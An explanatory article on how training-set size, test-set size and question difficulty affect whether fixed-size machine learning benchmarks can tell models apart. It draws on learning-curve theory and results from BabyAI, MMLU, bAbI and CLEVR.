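# Why fixed-size benchmarks stop telling AI models apart

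## What a fixed-size benchmark is, and the two sizes that matter

A machine learning benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives it four parts: a learning problem, which states what the model has to predict; data divided into a training set and an evaluation (or test) set by a rule called the split; a metric, which turns right and wrong answers into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks models by that score. The scheme dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded had made any progress. It had researchers build models on public data for concrete problems, then scored the models on unseen data.

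Most benchmarks have kept the fixed size of that arrangement. The designers choose the training examples (if there are any) and the test questions once, and every model gets the same ones. Models improve while the test stays the same, and eventually many such tests stop separating good models from each other. People then complain that the benchmark was too small or too big, often without saying which size they mean.

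### A small example: "go to the red ball"

Language grounding means linking words to objects, places or actions in an image or a simulated world. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple world for studying it, a flat grid of cells with rooms, doors, keys, boxes and balls in various colours. The model steers an agent around the grid. At each step it receives an instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and a description of the 7-by-7 block of cells in front of the agent, then chooses a move. The ball may lie outside that block, and the grid may also contain a green ball or a red box, so the model has to look around and pick out the right object.

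The training set consists of demonstrations. A hand-written program completes a mission (one instruction in one starting layout), and the record of its moves becomes one example for the model to imitate. The test set is a batch of fresh missions. On each of them the model either succeeds within the permitted number of steps or fails, and its score is the share of successes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

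Here $n$ is the number of test missions, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model completes mission $i$ and 0 if it does not.

Researchers want to know how often the model would succeed over an endless supply of missions of the same kind, and the score only estimates that. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test questions are independent of the model (it has not trained on them, for instance), are drawn at random from a single population, and are numerous enough. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get over the endless supply.

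A benchmark is also narrower than the task behind it. Following instructions in English is a task, and BabyAI's grid, vocabulary and success rule make up one benchmark for it. Bowman and Dahl (2021) make this distinction for language tests in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* and add that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

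### Training-set size, test-set size and difficulty

Training-set size, N, is the number of examples that a model can learn from before the test. In the grid world, it is the number of demonstrations. Almost any model will do badly after ten demonstrations, but even a simple one may master the instruction after a million. A model's learning curve plots its error or accuracy against N, and its sample efficiency is how few examples it needs to reach a given level of performance.

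Test-set size, n, is the number of questions the score averages over. Raising n makes the score more precise but doesn't change the model's ability. One lucky success raises the score by ten points on a ten-question test, but by only a tenth of a point on a thousand-question test, where most of the luck cancels out.

Neither number says anything about how hard the questions are. The BabyAI results show this rather well, although the platform's purpose was to measure how much data a model needs. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained one model design separately on each of 19 levels, always with a million demonstrations, and scored it on 512 episodes per level. On the red-ball level it completed every mission. Where the instruction strung several "go to" commands together in a maze of rooms, it completed 95.4%. On the last level, where the agent may have to find the key to a locked door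 that the instruction never mentions, it managed 77%. N and n were the same throughout, so size cannot explain the spread. (The training runs did differ a little: 40 passes over the data for single rooms, 20 for mazes.)

Something similar happened in 2019, when the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of English-comprehension tests, invited researchers to submit datasets. Bowman and Dahl recount that the organisers had to leave the large majority off the leaderboard because the language model BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Adding more questions of the same kind would have measured BERT's performance more precisely without lowering it.

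Much of the confusion about "small" and "large" benchmarks comes from not separating these three factors. When Bowman and Dahl write that datasets need to be "much harder and/or much larger", they mean larger test sets, and they write "and/or" because a test with harder questions needs fewer of them. A reader who took this as advice to collect more training data might well make the problem worse by moving every model's score closer to the maximum.

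### From training on the benchmark to meeting only its questions

Until about 2020, a model normally learned from a benchmark's own training set before it took the test. By the late 2010s this usually meant fine-tuning, in which researchers took a model that had already learned from a large body of text (a pretrained model) and trained it further on the benchmark's examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made that step optional. A user could put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model would often pick up what to do. This is called few-shot use, and giving no examples is called zero-shot use. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) noted that the few-shot method "removes the need for a large fine-tuning set" and introduced MMLU, a benchmark designed around that method. MMLU has multiple-choice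 questions in 57 subjects, with five solved questions per subject to put in the prompt and 14,079 questions in the test set. N had shrunk almost to nothing, though the five examples still helped the largest GPT-3, which scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes many of the newer benchmarks as built for zero-shot or few-shot use.

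The change altered which size matters. When models train on the benchmark's own data, both sizes matter, because N affects how much the models differ by the time they are tested, and n determines whether the scores can show that difference. When models are given only the test questions, N is zero or close to it, so the designer can adjust only n and the difficulty of the questions.

Training data still affects the result, but the benchmark's designer no longer controls that data. The same MMLU experiments included UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) that other researchers had fine-tuned on different question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, beating the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares this to an exam in which a weaker student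 may have scored higher by cramming harder. It proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, which would deliberately bring N back.

BabyAI changed in the same way. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) turned the agent's view into sentences ("a wall 5 steps ahead") and tested general-purpose language models on the game with no demonstrations. It used 25 randomly generated episodes for each of five kinds of task, so n = 125.

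| Benchmark as run | N | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, red-ball level | 1,000,000 demonstrations | 512 episodes | 100% |
| BabyAI, last level | 1,000,000 demonstrations | 512 episodes | 77% |
| MMLU, largest GPT-3 | 5 questions per subject | 14,079 questions | 43.9% |
| BabyAI with language models, GPT-4o | 0 | 125 episodes | 77.6% |

Someone who calls the original BabyAI a large benchmark and MMLU a small one is right about N and wrong about n.

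### Ties at the bottom, in the middle and at the top

A benchmark discriminates between two models if it shows a difference between them that is larger than measurement noise. In the 2024 results of Paglieri and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 77.6% of the BabyAI episodes, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B completed 73.2%, with a standard error of 4.0. If the two errors are independent, the 4.4-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.7^2 + 4.0^2} \approx 5.4$ points, which is larger than the gap itself. GPT-4o may have been the better player, but 125 episodes are too few to tell. They were enough to distinguish GPT-4o from the smallest Llama in the comparison, which scored 8%. A test's statistical power is the chance that a test of that size detects a real difference of a given size, and here it was high for big gaps and low for small ones.

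Scores also have a practical range, which is often narrower than 0 to 100%. The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach in practice. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ceiling can be below 100% because some test items are labeled wrongly, so a model that answers them correctly loses points. The floor is the score from guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers and about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU. Although MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, it could do little to rank these models because the questions were too hard for all three.

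*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. Reaching human level is not the same as saturation, because models can match people and still differ measurably from each other.

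By these definitions, the 2024 BabyAI scores look like stagnation. The four best models in the text version of the game scored between 68% and 78%, too close to rank reliably, but they had plenty of room to improve, since BabyAI's hand-written program can solve every level. This kind of stagnation can end when someone adds test questions or a better model arrives. There was still room in 2026, when Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four of the BabyAI tasks, again without worked examples. Its results improved substantially once it could look up where unseen objects might be. On two other text games, one about household chores and one about school science, the same model came close to saturation even without this help.

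In practice the two states are often hard to tell apart, because few benchmarks come with a trustworthy estimate of their ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A leaderboard can also go flat because researchers have lost interest and stopped trying to beat the record, a cause that Ott and colleagues list alongside technical stagnation and a true ceiling.

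Saturation is not always bad. If a test is valid, meaning that a high score on it shows the skill it is meant to measure, then a tie at the top can mean that the task is solved. The standard example is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to test new methods. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, and researchers regard the problem as essentially finished. Similarly, if every model walks to the red ball every time, then the task is easy for all of them, and a tie is the correct result.

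That "if" matters a great deal, though. Bowman and Dahl describe how systems matched or passed human scores on SuperGLUE, its predecessor GLUE and the reading test SQuAD 2, while systems that had topped such leaderboards could still fail dramatically on simple cases of the skills being tested. The tie at the top came from the limits of the tests, and only questions from outside the tests revealed those limits.

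If a fixed-size benchmark has too little training data or too few questions, models all do badly or differ by no more than noise. Capable models can tie near the top when the benchmark has plenty of training data or many questions they find easy.

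## How the size of the training set hides differences between models

On BabyAI's red-ball level, two models would probably tie after ten demonstrations and again after a million, with a visible difference only somewhere in between. The designer's choice of training set size therefore determines how much of the difference between two models a benchmark shows.

With almost no training examples, every model more or less guesses, so their scores are similar. As examples are added, the model that learns faster pulls ahead. The slower model later starts to catch up, because it still has many errors to remove and the faster one has few. If both can learn the task in the end, they finish with similar scores near the maximum.

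### The usual shape of a learning curve

To draw a learning curve, researchers train the same model design from scratch on training sets of several sizes and measure its error on unseen questions each time. Any single training set may be a lucky or unlucky draw, so they average over several sets of each size. (Some people also use the term for a plot of progress during one training run, which is a different thing.) A formula that often fits the results well is a power law with an offset:

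$$e(N) = \alpha + \eta N^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Here $e(N)$ is the error after training on N examples, and $\alpha$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data, either because the model design cannot represent the right rule or because some questions have ambiguous or wrong answers. More data can remove the rest of the error, where $\eta$ sets how much of it there is and $\gamma$ sets how fast it shrinks.

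Theory typically gives an exponent of $\gamma = -0.5$ (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*), so four times the data halves the removable error. Measured exponents are often closer to zero. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews an experiment on translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition in which the exponents ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. Ten times the data removes 55% of the removable error at −0.35 and 15% at −0.07.

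If two models have the same $\alpha$ and the same $\gamma$, the gap between them is $(\eta_B - \eta_A)N^{\gamma}$, which shrinks towards zero as the training set size $N$ grows. If their values of $\alpha$ differ, the gap approaches that difference. So a benchmark with a very large $N$ mostly measures how well models would perform with unlimited data, and its score barely reflects how quickly they improve as data is added.

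The formula fails at very small N, where it can predict errors above 100%, although real models do no worse than guessing. Hoiem and colleagues left out training sets of fewer than 25 images per class because the results there departed from the curve. Other formulas can also fit better than the power law. Viering and Loog list 14 formulas and describe a study of 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in 13. The gap between two exponential curves eventually closes even faster than the gap between two power-law curves.

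### A worked example with two models

A simpler curve shows the rise and fall of the gap in full. Suppose a model's error is

$$e(N) = \frac{k}{N+k}$$

This curve is illustrative. Error starts at 100% with no data and falls towards zero, and $k$ is the number of examples the model needs to reach 50% error. If $k$ is 1,000 for model A and 4,000 for model B, then B needs four times as many examples as A to reach any given error.

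| Training examples (N) | Error of A | Error of B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 97.6% | 6.7 |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

To find where the gap peaks, subtract one error from the other and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by N:

$$\text{gap}(N) = \frac{k_B}{N+k_B} - \frac{k_A}{N+k_A} = \frac{k_B - k_A}{N + \dfrac{k_A k_B}{N} + k_A + k_B}$$

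Only the first two terms of the denominator depend on N. Their product is always $k_A k_B$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The gap is therefore widest when $N = \sqrt{k_A k_B}$, which here is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 4{,}000} = 2{,}000$ examples.

A designer would not have to hit that number exactly, because the gap between A and B stays above 10 points from about 160 examples to about 25,000. The maximum gap depends only on the ratio of the two $k$ values. A ratio of 4 gives a peak of 33 points, but if B needed only 25% more data than A, the gap would never exceed 5.6 points at any N.

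The table also shows that at a million examples, B still makes four times as many mistakes as A. But on a test of 1,000 questions, A would make about one mistake and B about four, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase.

In practice, data augmentation, which trains an image-recognition network on randomly cropped and flipped versions of its images, can multiply the value of data by a roughly constant factor. When Hoiem and colleagues trained a network this way, it did about as well as it would have done without augmentation on 1.8 times as many images.

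### What pretraining is worth at different sizes

The same experiments include two models whose gap shrinks with more training data, much as in the example. Both are ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and both learn to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. One starts from random parameters, and the other was pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On the fitted curves, the pretrained network's error is about 31 points lower with 25 training images per class, 18 points lower with 100, and 9 points lower with 400 (18.9% against 27.9%). The full CIFAR-100 training set has 500 images per class, so running the benchmark in the usual way shows the gap only where it is small.

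Hoiem and colleagues wanted to report this kind of information in a table, next to the ordinary score. The three parameters of the power law turned out to be unsuitable, because small changes in the measurements can shift all three a good deal while the curve itself barely moves. They proposed two steadier numbers instead: the error at the full training-set size, $e_N$, and the data-reliance, $\beta_N$, which measures how much the error would change with a different amount of data:

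$$\beta_N = -2\eta\gamma N^{\gamma}, \qquad e(d \cdot N) \approx e_N + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - 1\right)\beta_N$$

The second formula estimates the error after multiplying the training set by $d$. The error rises by $\beta_N$ with a quarter of the data and falls by half of $\beta_N$ with four times the data. On CIFAR-100, this data-reliance is 7.3 for the pretrained network and 18.2 for the network without pretraining. Quadrupling the data should therefore bring their errors to about 15.2% and 18.8%, shrinking the pretrained network's lead from 9 points to less than 4. With unlimited data, the formula even predicts a lower error for the network without pretraining. But Hoiem and colleagues trust their curves only up to about four times the measured range, and they conclude only that the advantage of pretraining may disappear.

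Data-reliance can also distinguish models that look tied on a leaderboard. In a made-up example from the same work, two models have errors of 25.3% and 25.2% on the full training set, but data-reliances of 4.6 and 8.4. By the formula, the first model's error would be almost 4 points lower than the second's with a quarter of the data, and 2 points higher with four times as much.

### When the better model depends on N

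Those two models tie because their learning curves cross near the training set size that happened to be tested. The standard explanation for such a crossing is that one model is more flexible than the other. A simple model has few parameters to fit, so its error levels off quickly, but its $\alpha$ stays high if the true rule is too complicated for it. In that case, a flexible model eventually reaches a lower error, though it needs more examples to fit its many parameters.

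Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions about the inputs. Logistic regression did better on smaller training sets and trees did better on larger ones. Viering and Loog, who regard this as perhaps the most convincing evidence on the subject, report that the learning curves crossed on 15 of the 36 datasets. They also mention a comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes, an even simpler classifier, in which 7 of 15 pairs of curves crossed. These counts may be too low, since curves can cross beyond the largest available training set.

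It is less clear how often this happens with deep networks. Viering and Loog cite one paper that suggests these networks' curves do not cross. Hoiem and colleagues found that making a pretrained network deeper lowered its error without making it more reliant on data. Contrary to the textbook account, the deeper network was therefore the better choice on small training sets too.

But the ranking of two models can change as the training set grows. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained several networks to detect cancer in PatchCamelyon (PCam), a collection of small microscope images of lymph-node tissue. DenseNet121 beat MobileNetV2 by 2.6 points of accuracy with 24 training examples and by 0.8 with 80. MobileNetV2 was ahead by 0.9 points with 240 examples and by 0.3 with 400, and the two were level at 640. A benchmark built from these images would therefore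 have favoured either network or neither, depending on the number of training examples.

These leads are averages over 50 repetitions of the whole experiment, with 20 training runs in each, scored on almost 245,000 images. An ordinary benchmark run is far noisier. At 240 examples, a single run with its own small test set ranked the two networks correctly in only 46% of the repetitions.

The gap between two models does not always rise and fall as neatly as in the worked example. A third network in the experiment, WideResNet101_2, trailed DenseNet121 at every training set size, by 4.4 points at 24 examples, 6.7 at 80, 2.5 at 240 and 4.0 at 640. All three networks were still well below perfect accuracy at 640 examples, so the final narrowing may happen only with larger training sets, or the networks may differ in $\alpha$.

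Some learning curves do not fall steadily. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes "peaking", in which the error rises to a maximum and then falls. In some classifiers the peak appears when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of input measurements. The survey also describes "dipping", in which the error falls at first, then rises and never recovers. Dipping requires a model that cannot represent the right rule and a training procedure that optimises something other than the benchmark's metric. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a large database of learning curves and found significant misbehaviour of some kind in about 14% of them, almost twice the earlier estimates. If a benchmark uses a training set size at which one model's error peaks, that model will rank lower than it would with either less data or more.

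### Where extra training data stops mattering

Few datasets are big enough to show much of the flat end of a learning curve. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues at Google (2020) built one that is, generating millions of questions about films and the people who make them, such as "Did M0 direct M2 and marry M1", where the codes stand for names. Each question comes with the database query that would answer it. A Transformer, the network design behind most language models, had to translate the question into the query.

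When the test questions were a random sample from the same pool as the training questions, the researchers could vary the number of training examples from 9,500 to 8.7 million. Error rates fell roughly along a power law at first, then began to flatten somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 examples. The remaining 8 million or so examples improved the score only slightly.

They also built harder splits, in which the test questions combine familiar words and grammar rules in unfamiliar ways. Their measure of unfamiliarity, compound divergence, is 0 for a random split and rises as the combinations in the test set become less like those in the training set. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy on three of these splits.

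| Training examples (N) | Random split (divergence 0) | Divergence 0.2 | Divergence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,314 | 98.6% | 41.7% | 2.1% |
| 103,132 | 99.6% | 67.8% | 13.9% |
| 309,395 | 99.5% | 86.7% | 30.1% |
| 1,031,270 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 56.4% |

With 10,314 training examples, a better model could gain at most 1.4 points on the random split. The same number is too few for the hardest split shown, where the model gets almost everything wrong. Whether a training set is too big therefore depends on the test, and a designer has to measure where models stand on that test's curve to find out.

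The experiment is limited evidence about ties between models. It used one small Transformer with a fixed number of training steps. Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the flattening comes mainly from this fixed budget, and that a large enough model would have kept improving for longer. Because the experiment tested only one model design, the curves show where extra data stops helping that design, but they don't directly measure how far apart two designs would be.

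### A small training set chosen on purpose

At least one benchmark's designer chose the training set size with ties between models in mind. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) fine-tunes pretrained language models on tasks in Danish, Swedish and Norwegian and then tests them. To choose the size, Nielsen ran a group of models on shortened versions of several datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of Danish tweets, and plotted their scores and running times against the number of training examples. Nielsen settled on 1,024 examples, a size at which the models still differed and the runs finished in reasonable time. Nielsen also favored a small training set because it makes the result depend more on what the model learned in pretraining and less on the fine-tuning.

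Nielsen judged the differences by eye, so 1,024 is not an optimum as the worked example defines it. The PCam researchers' figures for a similar task suggest 1,024 is a sensible order of magnitude. Eve and colleagues also trained two pretrained language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews. BERT led by 2.9 points after training on 1,000 reviews and by 0.6 after 3,000.

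Nielsen wanted the test set, unlike the training set, to be as large as possible, and settled on 2,048 questions because the smallest dataset allowed no more. Few benchmarks separate training set size from test set size this clearly.

When N is small, the results depend more on which examples happen to be drawn. In the PCam experiment, the difference between DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 varied from one repetition to the next with a standard deviation of 3.1 points at 24 examples and 0.4 points at 640. A designer who shrinks the training set to widen the gap between models also increases the noise, and has to repeat the training to compensate. ScandEval trains and tests every model ten times on each dataset. bAbI, CLEVR and gSCAN, three artificial datasets of stories, pictures and commands, use very different values of N.

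### Is a large training set closer to real use?

A company with ten million labelled examples has no reason to care which model learns best from 1,000. On this view, models that tie on a large training set are equally good with the data people actually have, and a benchmark that shrinks the training set creates a difference no user will notice.

The score at large N is the right one for users who will train on about as many examples as the benchmark provides, if those examples resemble the cases the model will meet and the users care only about the finished model. A smaller benchmark could mislead them. Someone who tested logistic regression against decision trees on a few hundred cases might pick logistic regression, then deploy it after training on enough data for decision trees to do better. A user who expects a million queries should also want to know whether a model gets 0.1% or 0.4%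 of them wrong, since that is the difference between 1,000 mistakes and 4,000. To measure that difference, the benchmark needs more test questions, not less training data.

However, the argument assumes plentiful data, which many fields lack. Eve and colleagues looked at the most-used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples in total. They studied research datasets, not company data, but they attribute the small sizes to the cost of having people label medical images or text, which companies also face.

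A large training set can also contain too few examples of cases that matter. After a million training examples, the Transformer in the film-question experiment answered 99.5% of randomly chosen questions correctly, but only 56% of those with the most unfamiliar combinations. A user with a huge dataset still meets rare combinations, and for those the model is effectively back on the steep part of its learning curve. A random test set drawn from the same dataset would contain too few rare combinations to affect the score.

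Researchers who compare methods rather than finished products have a further reason to look at smaller training sets. Pretraining and data augmentation are largely meant to get better results from limited data, and Hoiem and colleagues argue that the standard test, which uses a single training set size, is a poor way to judge them. Pretraining might look almost worthless on a large enough training set.

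Viering and Loog recommend that benchmarks test models at several training-set sizes, so that each user can look up the result closest to their own situation. They are wary of reducing these results to one number. The average score across sizes, for example, treats every size as equally likely and hides any point where one model overtakes another. Testing at several sizes requires more training runs. Hoiem and colleagues estimate that four may be enough, using the full training set, half of it, a quarter and an eighth, though comparing models that perform very similarly would take more.

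## Training size and difficulty in practice: bAbI, CLEVR and gSCAN

Programs generated the stories, pictures and commands in bAbI, CLEVR and gSCAN, so the designers could make the training sets as large as they liked. bAbI comes with 1,000 or 10,000 training examples per task, while gSCAN has about 368,000 in total and CLEVR about 700,000. Researchers have also run some of the same models on each dataset with less data or harder questions, which helps show what separates models that looked alike. The results date from 2016 to 2022, and most of the models were small networks that learned the task from the benchmark's own training set.

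### bAbI: short stories with one-word answers

Weston, Bordes, Chopra and Mikolov presented bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They wrote 20 tasks that each test one skill, an idea they borrowed from software testing. In task 2, a story contains the sentences "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football", and the question is where the football is. The model has to combine the two sentences and answer in one word.

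bAbI has no pictures, but it comes close to language grounding. Behind most of the stories is a small simulated world in which people walk from room to room and pick up, drop or hand over objects. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) describes 12 of the tasks in this way, as a series of events, a way of putting the events into sentences, and a question about them. The model gets only the sentences and has to work out from them where everything is.

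The bAbI tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. In task 1, stories average 6 sentences, and one sentence contains the answer. Stories average about 16 sentences in task 2 and about 52 in task 3, where the model has to combine three sentences to find the answer. After training on 1,000 examples of each task, MemN2N, an early network that stores the sentences it has read in a separate memory, got 0% of the questions wrong on task 1, 8.3% on task 2 and 40.3% on task 3.

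Those error rates come from *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a network called EntNet. EntNet has a set of memory slots, each of which can follow one person or object, and it updates them as the story goes on. Like most researchers at the time, Henaff and colleagues concentrated on the version with 10,000 examples per task. A model fails a task if it gets more than 5% of the questions wrong. The last column of the table leaves out task 16 and is calculated from the task-by-task results.

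| Model, 10,000 examples per task | Mean error | Tasks failed | Mean error without task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTM | 20.1% | 16 | 18.3% |
| MemN2N | 4.2% | 3 | 1.7% |
| DNC | 3.8% | 2 | 1.1% |
| DMN+ | 2.8% | 1 | 0.6% |
| EntNet | 0.5% | 0 | 0.6% |

In bAbI's Task 16, the model has to infer an animal's colour from other animals of the same species. EntNet answered 0.2% of the questions wrong, while the other four models answered between 45% and 55% wrong. EntNet and DMN+, the next-best model, had the same average error on the other 19 tasks, so EntNet's entire lead came from Task 16.

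With 1,000 examples per task, EntNet did much worse. Its mean error was 29.6% and it failed 15 tasks, while MemN2N had a mean error of 13.9% and failed 11. EntNet was therefore 15.7 points behind MemN2N, after being 3.7 points ahead with 10,000 examples per task. The two gaps aren't fully comparable, because the 10,000-example results used a larger MemN2N. Still, a reader who saw only the popular 10,000-example version of bAbI would have picked the wrong network for a small dataset. Henaff and colleagues called the 1,000-example setting an open problem that would require models with better sample efficiency, and BabyAI's designers later made the amount of data a model needs their main measure.

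Two years later, *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reported results for both training sizes. An ordinary Transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of different layers, while a Universal Transformer passes it through the same layer repeatedly. In the variant with "dynamic halting", a learned rule sets the number of passes separately for each sentence of the story. The table gives mean error over the 20 tasks for models trained on each task alone and for models trained on all 20 together.

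| Model | 10,000 examples, separate | 10,000 examples, together | 1,000 examples, separate | 1,000 examples, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 15.2% | 22.1% | 21.8% | 26.8% |
| Universal Transformer | 0.23% | 0.47% | 5.31% | 8.50% |
| Universal Transformer with halting | 0.21% | 0.29% | 4.55% | 7.78% |

When the models learned each task separately, the two variants of the Universal Transformer differed by 0.02 points with 10,000 training examples and by 0.76 points with 1,000. The 10,000-example version of bAbI has 1,000 test questions per task, so 0.02 points is four answers out of 20,000. Neither variant failed a task with 10,000 examples, but one failed five tasks and the other failed three with 1,000. When the models learned all the tasks together, the gap was 0.18 points with the larger training set and 0.72 with the smaller.

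A large training set hides the difference between two models only if both can learn the task from it. The ordinary Transformer was about 15 points behind with 10,000 examples and 16 points behind with 1,000, so the extra data barely helped it catch up. Dehghani and colleagues tried different sizes and settings, but it overfitted every time, fitting the training stories without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

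The way researchers reported bAbI scores also hides how much results vary between runs. Both Henaff and colleagues and Dehghani and colleagues trained their models ten times from different random starting points and reported the run that did best on separate validation questions. Over 20 runs, DNC got 39.2% of task 2 wrong on average, but its best run got only 0.4% wrong. If the Universal Transformers varied even a fraction as much, a gap of 0.76 points between two best runs is weak evidence that halting helps a model learn from little data.

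By the end of 2018, bAbI with 10,000 training examples had little left to measure. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, trained one network on all 20 tasks together and passed every one, with a mean error of 0.285% and without picking the best of several runs. They also found that about 6% of the examples in task 16 have more than one defensible answer. In one story, one frog is green and two are grey, and the model must give the colour of a fourth. This ambiguity should keep the highest possible score on the task below 100%, but EntNet's 0.2% error suggests that a model can learn which answer the generating program marks as correct. If so, the last few points on the task have little to do with reasoning.

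Researchers still use bAbI. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) includes an expanded version and notes that its small vocabulary and cast of characters may limit how far the results generalise.

### CLEVR: the same models on a tenth of the data

CLEVR tests whether a model can answer questions about a picture. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (*CLEVR*, 2016) built it because models could exploit biases in similar earlier datasets to answer correctly without reasoning. A program places up to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders in a scene, renders the picture and composes questions about it, such as whether the block in front of the yellow cylinder has the same colour as the small thing to the right of the green object. According to *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), CLEVR has 100,000 pictures and 864,968 questions from 90 families of templates.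 About 700,000 of the questions are for training. This collection is fixed, whereas ShapeWorld, a similar project, can keep generating new pictures and captions.

Within two years, several models had passed the human score of 92.6% on CLEVR. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) lists 95.5% for the Relation Network, 96.9% for PG+EE, 97.7% for FiLM and 98.9% for the paper's own model, MAC. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) lists later scores of 99.1% for TbD and 99.7% for MDETR. Some models had extra help in training. PG+EE and TbD, for example, learned from the small programs behind the questions, which spell out each reasoning step.

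The models did not all tie. A 1.2-point gap between MAC and FiLM would be 180 answers on a test of 15,000 questions, far more than luck in the choice of questions would produce. But the scores were so close together that a large improvement in a model might raise its score by only a point or so.

Hudson and Manning then retrained MAC and three other models, FiLM, PG+EE and the older stacked attention model, on random samples of the training questions. Stacked attention had reached only 73.2% on the full set.

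| Training questions (N) | MAC | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (all) | 98.9% | 73.2% to 97.7% |
| 350,000 (half) | 97.6% | 70% to 93% |
| 175,000 (a quarter) | 94.3% | 50% to 77% |
| 70,000 (a tenth) | 85.5% | 49.0% to 54.9% |

MAC's lead over the best of the other models grows from 1.2 points with all the training data to 4.6 with half, 17 with a quarter and 31 with a tenth (70,000 questions). With a tenth of the data, however, FiLM and PG+EE score within 6 points of each other and of stacked attention, which both had beaten by more than 20 points on the full set. Giving the most frequent answer to each type of question already scores 42.1%, so all three had learned very little. Training on only 70,000 questions therefore made it easier to tell MAC from FiLM but harder to tell FiLM from stacked attention. Hudson and Manning's plot goes down to 1% of the data, or 7,000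 questions, but their text gives no scores below a tenth.

One reason for caution is that MAC's inventors ran the comparison. They used the original published code for the other models and averaged ten runs of each, which is better practice than reporting the best run. But the other models' designers had presumably chosen their settings for the full dataset, and different settings might have improved the results on a tenth of it.

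Comparing MAC with an altered version of itself avoids most of this problem. MAC works through a question in 12 steps. At each step, one part of the network selects the words to deal with next, and a separate part stores what has been found in the picture so far. When Hudson and Manning merged the two parts, accuracy fell by about 5 points with the full training set and by 20 points with a tenth of it. Testing this design choice only with the full set would therefore have shown about a quarter of the effect seen with the smaller one.

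Harder questions separated the same models too. CLEVR-Humans has questions that people wrote in their own words about CLEVR pictures, with about 18,000 for training. Without training on them, MAC, FiLM and a version of PG+EE that had learned from fewer programs scored 57.4%, 56.6% and 54.0%. After fine-tuning, they scored 81.5%, 75.9% and 66.6%. The gap between the best and worst of the three was then about 15 points, compared with 3.5 on CLEVR itself, where this version of PG+EE had scored 95.4%. The small number of training questions and the more varied language probably both contributed, but this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

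Mouselinos and colleagues kept the questions the same but trained a second network to move the objects in each picture so that the model under test would change its answer. A program checked that the correct answer stayed the same. When the second network had to find a strategy for just ten questions at a time, FiLM's average accuracy fell from 96.2% to 83.9% and MDETR's from 99.7% to 93.7%. In the worst set of ten for each model, accuracy fell from 100% to 48% for FiLM and 60% for MDETR. The gap in average accuracy between the two models grew from 3.5 points to almost 10 on scenes that should be no harder for a person. A score near 100% on CLEVR's own test set therefore overstated how reliably these models could reason about such scenes.

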